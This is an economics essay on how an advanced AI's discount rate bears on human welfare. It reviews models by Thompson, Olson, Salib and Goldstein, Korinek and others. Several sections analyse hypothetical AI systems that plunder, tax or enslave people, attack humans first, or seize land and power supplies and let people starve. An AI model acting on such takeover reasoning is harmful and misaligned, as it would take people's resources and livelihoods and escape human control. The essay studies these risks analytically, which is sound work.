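# Time preference of advanced AI agents and its effect on human welfare

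## What a discount rate is and how it governs the use of resources

Time preference is the degree to which an agent values a result less merely because it comes later. Someone has a positive time preference if they would rather have a meal today than an identical meal tomorrow, even when they are certain tomorrow's meal will arrive and that they will be just as hungry. Economists have used the idea for about a century to work out how much a person or a country should save.

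The idea also applies to AI systems, which may come to do nearly all valuable work and to control much of the land, energy and equipment that people now use to feed themselves. One can argue that patience in those systems would help people or that it would harm them. A patient owner of the world's resources has reason to keep anything that pays a steady return, which might include people. But a patient owner can also put off every present comfort, including other people's, to have a larger stock of resources later. Deciding between these arguments requires some economics that both tend to take for granted.

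### Discount rates and discount factors

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future value. When it reflects only pure time preference, with no allowance for risk or growing wealth, it is usually written ρ (rho). The discount factor, δ = 1/(1 + ρ), is the weight the agent gives next year relative to this one. An agent with ρ = 5% has a δ of about 0.952, so it values a benefit of 100 next year at about 95.2 now. An agent is patient if its discount rate is low, which means its discount factor is near 1.

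If a benefit one year away keeps a fraction δ of its value, a benefit t years away keeps δ^t. Because discounting compounds in this way, small differences in the discount rate produce very large differences in present value over long periods.

| Discount rate | Weight after 10 years | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Value now of one unit a year for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
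| 5% | 61% | 0.8% | practically nil | 20 |
| 1% | 91% | 37% | 0.005% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 |

The last column gives the sum of the weights on a payment that arrives at the end of every year, which is 1/ρ. Suppose a field yields one tonne of grain a year forever. An owner who discounts at 5% would ruin the field in exchange for anything above 20 tonnes of grain now, while an owner who discounts at 0.1% would do so only for more than 1,000 tonnes.

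Beard and Kaczmarek note in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the economist Nicholas Stern used the lowest rate in the table, 0.1% a year, to discount future wellbeing in his review of the economics of climate change. They add that the only reason he gave was that humanity might go extinct in the meantime.

### When to wait

Most things worth waiting for grow, so the best time to use a resource depends on its growth rate as well as the agent's discount rate. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) conclude that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster, in percent per year, than the agent discounts it, and should collect when the two rates become equal. They derive the same rule for the age at which animals mature, the timing of retirement, the extraction of minerals and the training of AI systems.

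Suppose a store of grain starts empty and gains one unit a year. Its growth rate is 10% a year after ten years, 5% after 20 and 4% after 25. An owner who discounts at 5% should empty it in year 20, when its growth rate has fallen to the discount rate, while one who discounts at 0.1% should wait until year 1,000. If the only choices are year 5 and year 25, the 5% owner should wait, because the store grows fivefold while the value the owner places on each unit falls by a factor of only 2.7. If the choices are year 5 and year 60, the same owner should choose year 5, because the store grows twelvefold while the value of each unit falls by a factor of more than 15.

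If rewards grow at a constant percentage that exceeds the discount rate, the agent waits forever, because waiting another year is always worth more. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a person who is wholly indifferent to timing in a world where savings always grow. This person consumes as little as possible, invests the rest, and becomes very rich while living in poverty. Ordinary savers avoid this because extra consumption does them less and less good. The first meal of the day is worth more to them than the tenth, so they are better off spreading meals over time than saving them all for one distant date. An agent that values the millionth unit as much as the first has no such reason to stop saving, unless growth reaches some physical limit.

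The owners of a mineral deposit can sell the ore now or leave it in the ground, where it does not multiply but its price can rise. If the price, net of extraction costs, rises faster than their discount rate, they leave the ore where it is. If it rises more slowly, they all sell at once and the price collapses. The market settles where the net price rises at the discount rate, a result known as Hotelling's rule. Owners with a lower discount rate therefore extract the ore more slowly.

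Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting itself to three broad origins:

- **Intrinsic impatience.** The agent simply prefers sooner to later. This is pure time preference, ρ.
- **Hazard.** The agent may die, or something may destroy the reward, before the agent can collect it. A hazard rate is the yearly chance of this.
- **A growing standard of comparison.** The reward keeps its size while the yardstick lengthens. Offspring born later make up a smaller share of a growing population, and a fixed sum of money means less to someone who has become rich.

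Impatience and the risk of destruction add together, and they have similar effects on behaviour. An agent with no impatience and a 5% yearly chance of destruction acts much like an impatient agent that is sure to survive. The same ambiguity exists in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. Designers multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ (gamma). Tannira and Bettencourt point out that γ can also be read as the probability that the interaction continues, so γ = 0.99 means a 1% chance of termination at every step. A machine that expected to last for millennia would lack one of the main human reasons to hurry, though it could still have others.

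Uncertainty about the hazard makes an agent more patient about distant rewards. Suppose one agent knows it faces a 5% chance of destruction every year, while another thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or zero. The average hazard is the same, but the first agent has about an 8% chance of surviving 50 years and the second has about 50%, almost entirely because it may face no hazard at all. The second agent's discount rate therefore falls as the delay lengthens.

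Poverty can also look like impatience. People close to subsistence (the food, energy, land and other goods a person needs to stay alive) can give up almost no consumption, whatever the return. Tannira and Bettencourt show that such a person would appear, by standard measurements, to have a very high discount rate even if their ρ were the same as everyone else's. Someone comparing patient AI agents with poor people could easily mistake a difference in circumstances for a difference in time preference.

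### Patience and the rate of return

The rate of return is what a unit of resources earns per year in its best available use. It is a fact about the economy, and an owner meets it whatever the owner's patience. The standard link between the two is the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving founded this branch of economics:

r = ρ + ηg

- **r** is the yearly return at which a saver is content to save neither more nor less.
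- **ρ** is pure time preference.
- **g** is the growth rate of consumption.
- **η** (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With η = 1, a person who is twice as rich gets half as much good out of one more unit. With η = 2, a quarter as much.

A saver who gives up one unit of goods now gets back 1 + r units next year. Each of those units is worth less to the saver, by ρ because it comes later and by ηg because the saver will be richer by g. The saver therefore breaks even when r = ρ + ηg. If the goods might never arrive, the right-hand side also includes the hazard rate.

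Governments use the rule to judge public projects. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) sets the British rate at 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. The rate covers the same three origins of discounting: 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for expected growth in consumption, with η = 1. Growth accounts for more than half of it. At this rate, a benefit 30 years away keeps about 36% of its value.

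These values are disputed. Ramsey himself called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", at least as a principle for society, which would put ρ at zero. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, keep ρ at 0.5% but lower g to 1.5% and raise η to 1.25. They then subtract half a percentage point for rare disasters that would leave people alive but poor, since savings would be more valuable to those people, and arrive at 1.875%. The Treasury adds a percentage point for a different danger, a catastrophe that would wipe out the benefit, which makes waiting less attractive. Freeman and Groom also warn against taking the rule too literally, since it is a simplification and not an accounting identity.

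The growth term matters most for the question about AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) works through a case with ρ = 1% and η = 1. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the rate is 31%. With the same 30% growth and a perfectly patient saver (ρ = 0), the rate is 30%.

Even a perfectly patient agent faces a very high rate of return in a booming economy, and therefore a high opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative use) for anything it leaves alone. A unit that earns 30% a year grows to almost 14 units in a decade, while one that earns 2% grows to only 1.2. Because the patient agent cares about the end of the decade nearly as much as about today, it prefers the higher return. This matters for people because their labour and taxes may be a low return on the land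 they occupy.

If growth stops, g = 0 and the rule becomes r = ρ, and savers have accumulated capital until its return is no higher than their own rate of time preference. Time preference therefore accounts for little of the return during a boom and nearly all of it in a mature, stationary economy. Without growth, an asset that yields 2% is very attractive to an owner who discounts at 0.1% and unattractive to one who discounts at 5%.

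For a single saver who takes the return as given, the rule rearranges to g = (r − ρ)/η. A saver with a lower ρ saves more now, and their consumption grows faster. Even in a boom, patience therefore changes who holds the assets later, without changing the return. As η approaches zero, the formula breaks down, and the agent either consumes everything at once if r is below ρ or never consumes if r is above ρ.

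Fast growth may not lead to high interest rates, for reasons that include some given by Chow and colleagues themselves. If people care only about their standing relative to others, or if new goods keep extra consumption as valuable as ever, the growth term shrinks or vanishes. Risk could also hold down the rate on safe loans. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the economist Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero and the premium that shares earn over safe loans widens from 6% to more than 20%. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025) found that households might accept a lower return on productive capital for the strategic value of being wealthy, while interest rates came under upward pressure.

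These results weaken the inference from growth to bond yields, but they weaken the point about land and energy much less. In Maresca's 2026 model, safe loans pay almost nothing but shares still return over 20%, and an owner deciding what to do with a field has to compare each option with the field's productive uses.

### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living

People might still pay their way by working. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less than others do by making it, even if the others make it better. Suppose that in one day a machine and a person can each make either of two goods:

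| | Circuit boards per day | Baskets per day | Boards given up per basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The machine is better at making both boards and baskets. But it gives up ten boards for each basket it makes, while the person gives up a tenth of a board, so the person has the comparative advantage in baskets. If the person weaves baskets, the machine makes boards, and they trade each basket for anywhere between 0.1 and 10 boards, both end up with more than they could have made alone.

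Suppose a machine costs $10 a day to run and anyone can set up another. Competition then holds the price of a board at one cent and the price of a basket at ten cents. The person cannot charge more than ten cents for a basket, because the buyer would get a machine to weave it instead. The person would earn one cent a day making boards and a dollar a day making baskets. Trade therefore raises the person's income a hundredfold, but the person still starves if subsistence costs $5 a day.

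The example is consistent with Ricardo's theorem. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general point that the gains from trade are real but wages can still be at any level above zero. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task.) Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, while the price of having a machine do the same work limits what a person can be paid. Econlib, an economics website, describes a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills.

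The same Econlib article is nevertheless fairly optimistic, because it predicts that computing power will stay scarce. In the example, scarcity would help the weaver: if a day of machine time cost $1,000, a basket would sell for $10 and the weaver would earn $100. The article argues that chips are nearing the size of atoms, with perhaps a 140-fold gain in density left, and that computing will always need land, capital and electricity. The density limit is weak support, since it restricts how much fits on one chip but not how many chips there are. The need for land and electricity is a stronger reason to expect scarcity, but people also need both to feed themselves.

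Epoch AI bases its pessimistic case on this. In its model, output depends on labour L, capital K and land W through the formula Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A stands for technology and the exponents add up to 1. Competing employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output. If machines count as labour, and labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of 2^(−c). With c = 0.2, chosen for illustration, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital cuts wages by three quarters unless technology improves fourfold. According to the essay, technology could keep wages up for years, but they may fall once innovation slows. In past centuries wages could not stay below human subsistence for long, because the supply of workers shrank. With machines the floor is the cost of running a machine, which may be lower than the cost of feeding a person. The essay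 puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but these figures are its author's guesses, not results of the model.

A person who owns a field can, up to a point, ignore all this and grow food. Ricardo's theorem depends on that option more than people usually notice. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the theorem shows trade makes each side better off than it would be if left alone. This assumes that each side owns itself and what it uses to produce goods, and is free to refuse. Horses never had that choice, so the theorem did not protect them when cars arrived. The theorem also does not rule out conquest. Europeans could gain by trading with Native Americans, but could sometimes gain more by taking their land. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable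 than any human at nearly every task, might be in a similar position. Anyone who expects trade to protect people from a superintelligence has to explain why it would respect people's property.

### Patience, yield and concern

Arguments about patient AI often conflate three things that can vary independently: how patient the AI is, how much it gains from people compared with the best other use of the resources they live on, and whether it cares about people for their own sake.

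Suppose an AI controls a valley with a village in it. The villagers pay it 2 units of value a year, and solar panels on the same land would bring in 10, after all costs. Both streams run forever, so discounting reduces them by the same proportion, and no amount of patience makes the village the better use. If the villagers could pay 12, an equally patient AI with no concern for them would have a reason to keep them. If the AI gives weight to the villagers' lives, it may accept the loss and keep them even at 2 units a year. Its patience then affects whom it helps, since an impatient AI favours the people alive now over their grandchildren.

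If an AI can either seize everything in a village once, including the seed corn, or take a share of every harvest, which option is worth more to it depends on its discount rate. At a rate of 5%, a share of 2 units every year has a present value of 40 units, so the AI gains more by seizing everything if the village holds more than 40. At 0.1%, the same yearly share has a present value of 2,000 units, so the village would have to hold more than 2,000.

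## A patient superintelligence that taxes people instead of plundering them

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) makes the fullest argument that an AI's patience would protect people. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and asks when it would still leave people enough to live and work. An AI choosing between a village's seed corn and a share of its harvests is in much the same position as a bandit deciding whether to settle down. Thompson builds on this comparison, and much of his answer comes from an older theory of why rulers tax.

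### Roving and stationary bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including a large band led by White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred Feng, even though he robbed them continually and White Wolf would have robbed them and left.

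A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect such raids produce very little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps other thieves out can collect from the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them a reason to plant. He takes only part of what they produce and forbids anyone to kill or maim them. Olson calls this ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. If the ruler collects a third of any rise in national income, he gains by spending on roads or public order until the last dollar he spends raises that income by three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

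The comparison with cattle also indicates how much the subjects can expect. The ruler raises taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy so much that he would collect less. If that happens at a tax rate of one third, the last dollar he collects reduces the country's income by three dollars.

This depends on how far ahead the ruler looks. A ruler who cares only about the coming year will seize any asset worth more than that year's tax on it, and one who doesn't care about future output at all will behave like a roving bandit again. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why they might favour a dynasty even though the king's son was rarely the ablest candidate. He and Martin McGuire published formal proofs of the theory in 1996.

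Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's theory treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which describes Stalin and Mao poorly. Olson allows for rulers with expensive tastes, and observes that satisfying the Soviet dictators' preferences took up a large part of their country's output. But a ruler who wrecks his own tax base for other reasons is a bigger problem for the theory. The objection may be weaker for a superintelligence that pursues a fixed goal efficiently, since such an AI could be closer to Olson's calculating ruler than any human dictator has been.

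### Sanctions and rivals

Thompson's AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He considers four versions of the situation, with people less able to resist in each successive version.

In the first case, governments can still punish the AI. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. People then do nothing or impose a sanction, such as a fine or a cap on its electricity.

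| The AI's move | People's response | The AI's payoff | People's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade | Nothing | E | Their best outcome |
| Steal | Nothing | S, its best outcome | A loss of H, the harm from the theft |
| Steal | Sanction | A loss of P | A loss of C, the cost of the sanction |

The AI would most like to steal without punishment, but it prefers trade to a punished theft. People will punish a theft only if doing so hurts them less than tolerating it (C < H). If so, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc; otherwise, it steals. Patience makes no difference here, because a credible threat of punishment is enough by itself to deter theft.

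In the second version, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring territories. The game now repeats forever. Each year the AI can trade, steal or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. People can do nothing, attempt a useless sanction, or flee to a rival with part of their capacity to produce zinc. The AI gets S in the year it steals, T in each year it skims, s in each year after people have fled, and E in each year it trades, with S > T > s > E. People do best when the AI trades. They lose something when it skims, more if they live under a rival, and most if they stay with an AI that steals.

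Thompson assumes that people flee for good after the first theft. The AI therefore chooses between skimming T every year and stealing S once, then getting s afterward. It skims if it is patient enough; otherwise it steals, and people then live under a rival that takes less. Being able to leave can limit the damage people suffer from an impatient AI, but it doesn't prevent the first theft.

People's threat to leave for a rival AI is credible only if the rival would take less. Thompson suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. If all the AIs took as much as they could, people would gain nothing by leaving, and if the AIs colluded, people would in effect face only one.

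### One AI with no rival

The third version contains the main argument about patience. People cannot punish the AI or escape from it, so only the AI has a choice. It can trade, steal or tax, where taxing means taking part of what people produce and giving nothing back. Its payoffs have the same ranking as before, but income now falls to s after a theft because people have lost either the incentive or the means to produce much. People lose a moderate amount each year under taxation and nearly everything under theft.

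Trade drops out at once, because taxing pays the AI more every year. That leaves two options. Taxing brings in T every year, starting now, and its present value is T/(1 − δ). Plundering brings in S now and s in every later year, which is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

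Since δ = 1/(1 + ρ), the same condition in terms of the discount rate is

ρ ≤ (T − s)/(S − T)

The right-hand side is a rate of return. An AI that taxes this year gives up S − T, the extra amount it could have grabbed. In exchange it collects T − s more in every later year than it would have got from people it had ruined. Leaving people productive is an investment of S − T that pays T − s a year, and the AI makes the investment if the return is at least as high as its discount rate. (It has nowhere else to invest in this model, so the only hurdle is its own impatience.)

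If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI gives up 6 now by taxing instead of plundering, and gains 3 a year, a return of 50%. It taxes if its discount rate is 50% or lower, which means a discount factor of at least 2/3.

| Discount rate | Present value of taxing | Present value of plundering | Better for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 4,004 | 1,010 | Tax |
| 5% | 84 | 30 | Tax |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | Equal |
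| 100% | 8 | 11 | Plunder |

With these numbers, the AI hardly needs to be patient to prefer taxing. Thompson describes the conditions for restraint as surprisingly weak, and he expects a digital mind with backups and no natural lifespan to meet them easily. But the example favours restraint, because everything the AI could seize is worth only two and a half years of tax. Plunder becomes more attractive as people grow richer, unless their wealth also raises the tax they can pay. If S were 100 while T and s stayed the same, the return would be 3/96, or about 3%. An AI with a discount rate of 5% would then plunder, while one at 0.1% would still tax.

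The threshold also falls if plunder does little damage to later output, because the AI then has less reason to hold back. With S back at 10, suppose the AI could take everything and then force people to keep working almost as productively as before, so that s was 3.7. If it held back instead, it would give up 6 to gain only 0.3 a year, a return of 5%.

### What the AI is taxing

Thompson assumes the ranking of S, T and s. It is reasonable to suppose that S exceeds T, because a tax takes only part of what a thief could take. It is much less certain that T exceeds s, because people's continued work would have to be worth more to the AI each year than whatever it could get after plundering them. If s were larger than T, no amount of patience would make taxing the better choice.

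In a footnote, he argues from comparative advantage that people's work will stay valuable. The AI's processing power might be worth more in interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines than in producing zinc, he says, so it would leave the zinc to people and tax them on it. But the zinc, like the weaver's baskets, might not bring in enough to live on. The AI would also have to conclude that supporting people is a better use of their land and energy than building machines to mine the zinc.

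The model also holds the payoffs fixed, so the AI faces the same comparison every year, and if it taxes in the first year it always will. If machines gradually became cheaper while people's output stayed the same, an AI that had taxed for decades could eventually gain more from plunder, without having become any less patient.

Thompson adds that a patient AI might limit its own power. If people trusted it to keep to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, they would invest more, giving it more to tax. Some human rulers have limited themselves in this way. But in Olson's account an autocrat's promises are never fully credible, because no judge can overrule him. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts. A superintelligence with no rival would be even harder to hold to its promises. People would have to believe both that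 it was patient and that their future taxes would stay worth more to it than their present wealth, and they might have no way to check either.

### Payment in advance

In the last version, the AI has no lasting stake in people. There might be many AIs, each with only a weak hold on people's zinc and one chance to take it. Thompson adapts this version from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in later nineteenth-century west central Africa.

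Middlemen travelled inland in caravans, usually of about 70 or 80 people, to get ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages. They controlled the supply of guns and could retreat towards the coast after a raid, so they could often rob the villages they visited. Villagers protected themselves by keeping little in stock. They asked for goods such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco in advance, and only afterwards collected the ivory and rubber they owed. A caravan couldn't steal untapped rubber or take back tobacco that the villagers had already smoked. Extending credit also gave a caravan a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

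In Thompson's game, people first choose whether to produce a surplus of zinc for trade or only enough for their own needs. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them.

| What people produce | The AI's move | The AI's payoff | People's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A surplus | Steal | S, its best outcome | Their worst outcome |
| A surplus | Trade | E | Their best outcome |
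| A surplus | Ignore them | I | Their second-best outcome |
| Subsistence only | Steal | s, its worst outcome | A smaller loss |
| Subsistence only | Ignore them | I | A bare living |
| Subsistence only | Pay in advance | βE | Their best outcome |

The AI would steal any surplus, so people don't produce one. Stealing what remains is worth less to the AI than doing something else with its time, so it either ignores people and gets I now, or pays them now and receives zinc worth E later. If β is its discount factor for the wait, it pays in advance when β is at least I/E. If I = 4 and E = 5, β must be at least 0.8, so the AI makes the deal if its discount rate over the wait is at most 25%. People deliver the zinc because otherwise the AI comes back and takes what little they have.

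The AI therefore needs some patience even in a single encounter, because it has to wait for delivery. If it is too impatient, it leaves people alone at subsistence.

This result depends on a change in the ranking of payoffs. In the second and third versions, s is higher than E, so the AI would rather rob impoverished people than trade with anyone. Here s is the lowest payoff. Thompson justifies this by noting that theft takes energy and attention the AI could use elsewhere, which is plausible when people have almost nothing. Under the earlier ranking, the credit arrangement would fail because the AI would also rob people who produced only for subsistence.

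Credit gave little protection to African villages that held much of their wealth as slaves and livestock, which they could not leave uncollected in the forest. If plundering such a village was worth 4.5 to a caravan and trade was still worth 5, the caravan needed a discount factor above 0.9 to prefer trade. Less patient caravans robbed these villages, and the villagers demanded tribute from the more patient ones, partly to cover their losses. Leeson rarely finds credit in accounts from the first half of the nineteenth century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade, and often finds it after Angola abolished slave trading in 1836 and slavery in 1858. His main sources are the reports of about 20 European travellers, so the evidence is fairly thin, but the timing fits his explanation.

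An AI that wanted land, sunlight or ore would be more like the slave traders than the ivory traders, because these things already exist and people cannot withhold them by working less. Credit protects goods that people have yet to make, and only while the AI still needs people to make them.

### How people would live under the AI's protection

Thompson concludes that unrestrained plunder happens only if enforcement, exit and patience all fail at once. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the paper as a serious economic model of AI doom but did not examine its assumptions. It said the aim was to build a literature rather than treat any one paper as final.

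Thompson's claim that a single patient AI avoids the worst outcome is modest, because people still lose part of their output every year and get nothing for it. Olson's reasoning suggests that the AI would take as much as it could without reducing its own revenue. The model includes no minimum standard of living beyond what keeps people producing.

Thompson says that people's welfare gets worse with each version, but his payoffs do not support this for the last step. When the AI pays in advance, people receive the full gains from trade, which is their highest payoff, whereas under taxation they always lose. His ranking would make more sense if the AI could dictate the terms. Leeson notes that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid villagers only slightly more than they would get from subsistence without trade.

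Thompson accepts that an AI with an encompassing interest could enslave people. He argues that a patient owner would give them food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract over time, and would avoid torture insofar as torture reduced their output. The owner's self-interest would thus protect them from cruelty only when cruelty reduced what it could extract. By the same reasoning, a patient owner would have reason to raise children, who will work later, but not to keep alive people who will never again produce more than they consume, unless neglecting them would make others work less.

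He also considers an AI that has no use for human goods but harms people through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that people might be able to pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But he describes this AI as self-sufficient, so it isn't clear what people could offer it.

### Peace through repeated trade

Thompson's strongest AIs have nothing to fear from people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, which could lose a war. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it if its goals are inconvenient. It therefore has a reason to attack first, and because people can foresee this, so do they. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

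| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then sell a vaccine for computing time, for example, and a court could enforce a deal of that size.

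In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and either side can end the trading at any time by attacking for a payoff of 5,000. After 1,667 trades, a side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of rounds needed for peace.

Trade beats attack only if the AI is patient enough. Suppose each round of trade is worth 3, an attack is worth 5,000, and the AI discounts future rounds by a factor of δ per round. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after about 3,600 rounds. If δ is 0.999, it never does, because even the endless series is worth only 3,000.

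How patient the AI must be depends on the length of a round. With one trade a year, its discount rate would have to be below about 0.06% a year, which is lower than the rate Stern used for climate change. If it traded every day, a rate of up to about 24% a year would be low enough. Salib and Goldstein present their numbers as purely illustrative, so neither figure is an estimate of how patient a real AI would have to be. But peace is much easier to sustain when trade is frequent and valuable.

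They also require that the game have no fixed end. If both sides knew which round was the last, an attacker in that round would lose no future trade. Each side would then have a reason to attack one round earlier, before the other did, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. Their payoffs partly hide this problem by counting 5,000 as the attacker's total for the whole game, as if an attack wiped out its earlier profits. An AI that could keep those profits would choose in every round between 5,000 now and the value of all the trade still to come.

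Greater patience makes the AI more tolerant of the risk that people will attack, but it will still attack if it thinks that risk is high enough. When people attack, the AI gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it waits. If it values future trade at 5,100, barely more than the prize for attacking, it will keep the peace only if it puts the chance of a human attack below about 9%. If it is more patient and values the same trade at 10,000, it will keep the peace at any chance up to about 83%. Salib and Goldstein see legal rights partly as a way for people to show that they intend to trade.

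War also destroys resources, which gives even an impatient AI some reason to avoid it. In one example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than that. This reason weakens as the AI becomes surer of winning.

Salib and Goldstein's argument, like Thompson's, depends on people having something worth buying. Trade in existing resources can keep the peace only until those resources have changed hands, and then people have to sell their labour. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every task. If it is short of computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in energy, which it can spare. If it is short of energy, it will do the maintenance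 itself, because people use more energy for the same work. In that case, they write, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

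## When people yield less than the resources they use

Thompson's AI refrains from ruining people because their work brings in more each year than it could get afterward, and Salib and Goldstein's AI keeps the peace because people have something to sell. But people also use land, sunlight and materials that a capable enough AI could use itself. If the AI would earn more by covering a wheat field with solar panels, its patience may not protect the farmer, and in some cases a patient AI is more dangerous to him than an impatient one.

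### Rivals for the same resources

*Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Korinek, 2018) treats machines, like people, as agents that consume and work, whereas economists usually treat them as objects that somebody buys. People eat food and machines draw electricity, but Anton Korinek told the Darden School of Business that the economic function is the same, since both use scarce resources to keep going and both contribute labour.

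On this view, an economy needs buyers, but they need not be human. Machines could mine ore, generate power and build more machines, all for one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider two routes to such an economy. Rich people might enhance themselves until they were in effect another species, or autonomous machines might separate from humanity. Either way, the more productive group takes a growing share of the scarce resources, and most ordinary people fall below subsistence. This resembles Thomas Malthus's fear that the human population would outgrow its food supply, except that the population outgrowing its resources here consists mostly of machines.

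Korinek argues in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that wages have risen for two and a half centuries because workers stayed scarce while factories multiplied. Living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold as a result. That scarcity ends if a company can add workers by starting up another server farm. Korinek and Suh, in an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution under the title *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. They collapse if machines master every task people can do, and they may fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Shortages of things nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse.

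Full automation doesn't have to lower wages, however. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that if a robot can do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the price of electricity will rise. The owner of the power station will then earn as much as the worker did before, without the worker's pay having to fall. If robots, equipment and natural resources all grew together, adding robots would be like adding people to a country with plenty of room. In his basic model, wages reliably fall only if robots can replace people almost perfectly and the supply of something else, such as land, doesn't keep pace.

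Trammell thinks natural resources hold back production only weakly, because a small share of output currently pays for them. But that share could grow a great deal if machines kept multiplying. Better technology can't make up for scarce resources forever, because it has physical limits. Epoch AI points out that growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each new machine adds to the demand for land, and growing food becomes expensive because the same land could hold computers.

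People could also lose access to tools. Suppose a farmer can grow an extra $100 worth of food a day by using a tractor instead of a spade, and an AI could earn $1,000 a day with the same tractor. The AI can outbid the farmer, who goes back to the spade. Building more tractors helps only if the number of tractors grows faster than the number of AIs bidding for them.

Trammell has a model in which this happens without any shortage of land. Capital can either work alone or equip people:

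Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α(BL)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, z is the share of capital that equips people, and L is the number of workers. A is the productivity of capital working alone, and B is the productivity of workers. Owners shift capital between the two uses until the last unit earns the same in both. With α = ½ and one worker with B = 1, the worker gets equipment worth 1/(4A²) and a wage of 1/(4A). If A doubles, the worker loses three quarters of the equipment and half the wage. With these exponents, B would also have to double to restore the wage.

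A farmer with a spade can still live reasonably well if he has enough good land. The Amish, for example, do without much modern machinery. But they own their farms, and nobody has yet taken the land or offered them as much for it as a superintelligence might.

### Sparing a little sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else to offer. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but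 he has no reason to do so unless he wants what the money would achieve.

People might offer to work in exchange for sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Arnault might get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, but he can buy one for less elsewhere. An AI would trade sunlight for people's work only if it couldn't get more of what it wanted by using the sunlight itself. If people did make better use of the sunlight than any machine could, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggests that the AI might force them to work instead of trading with them.

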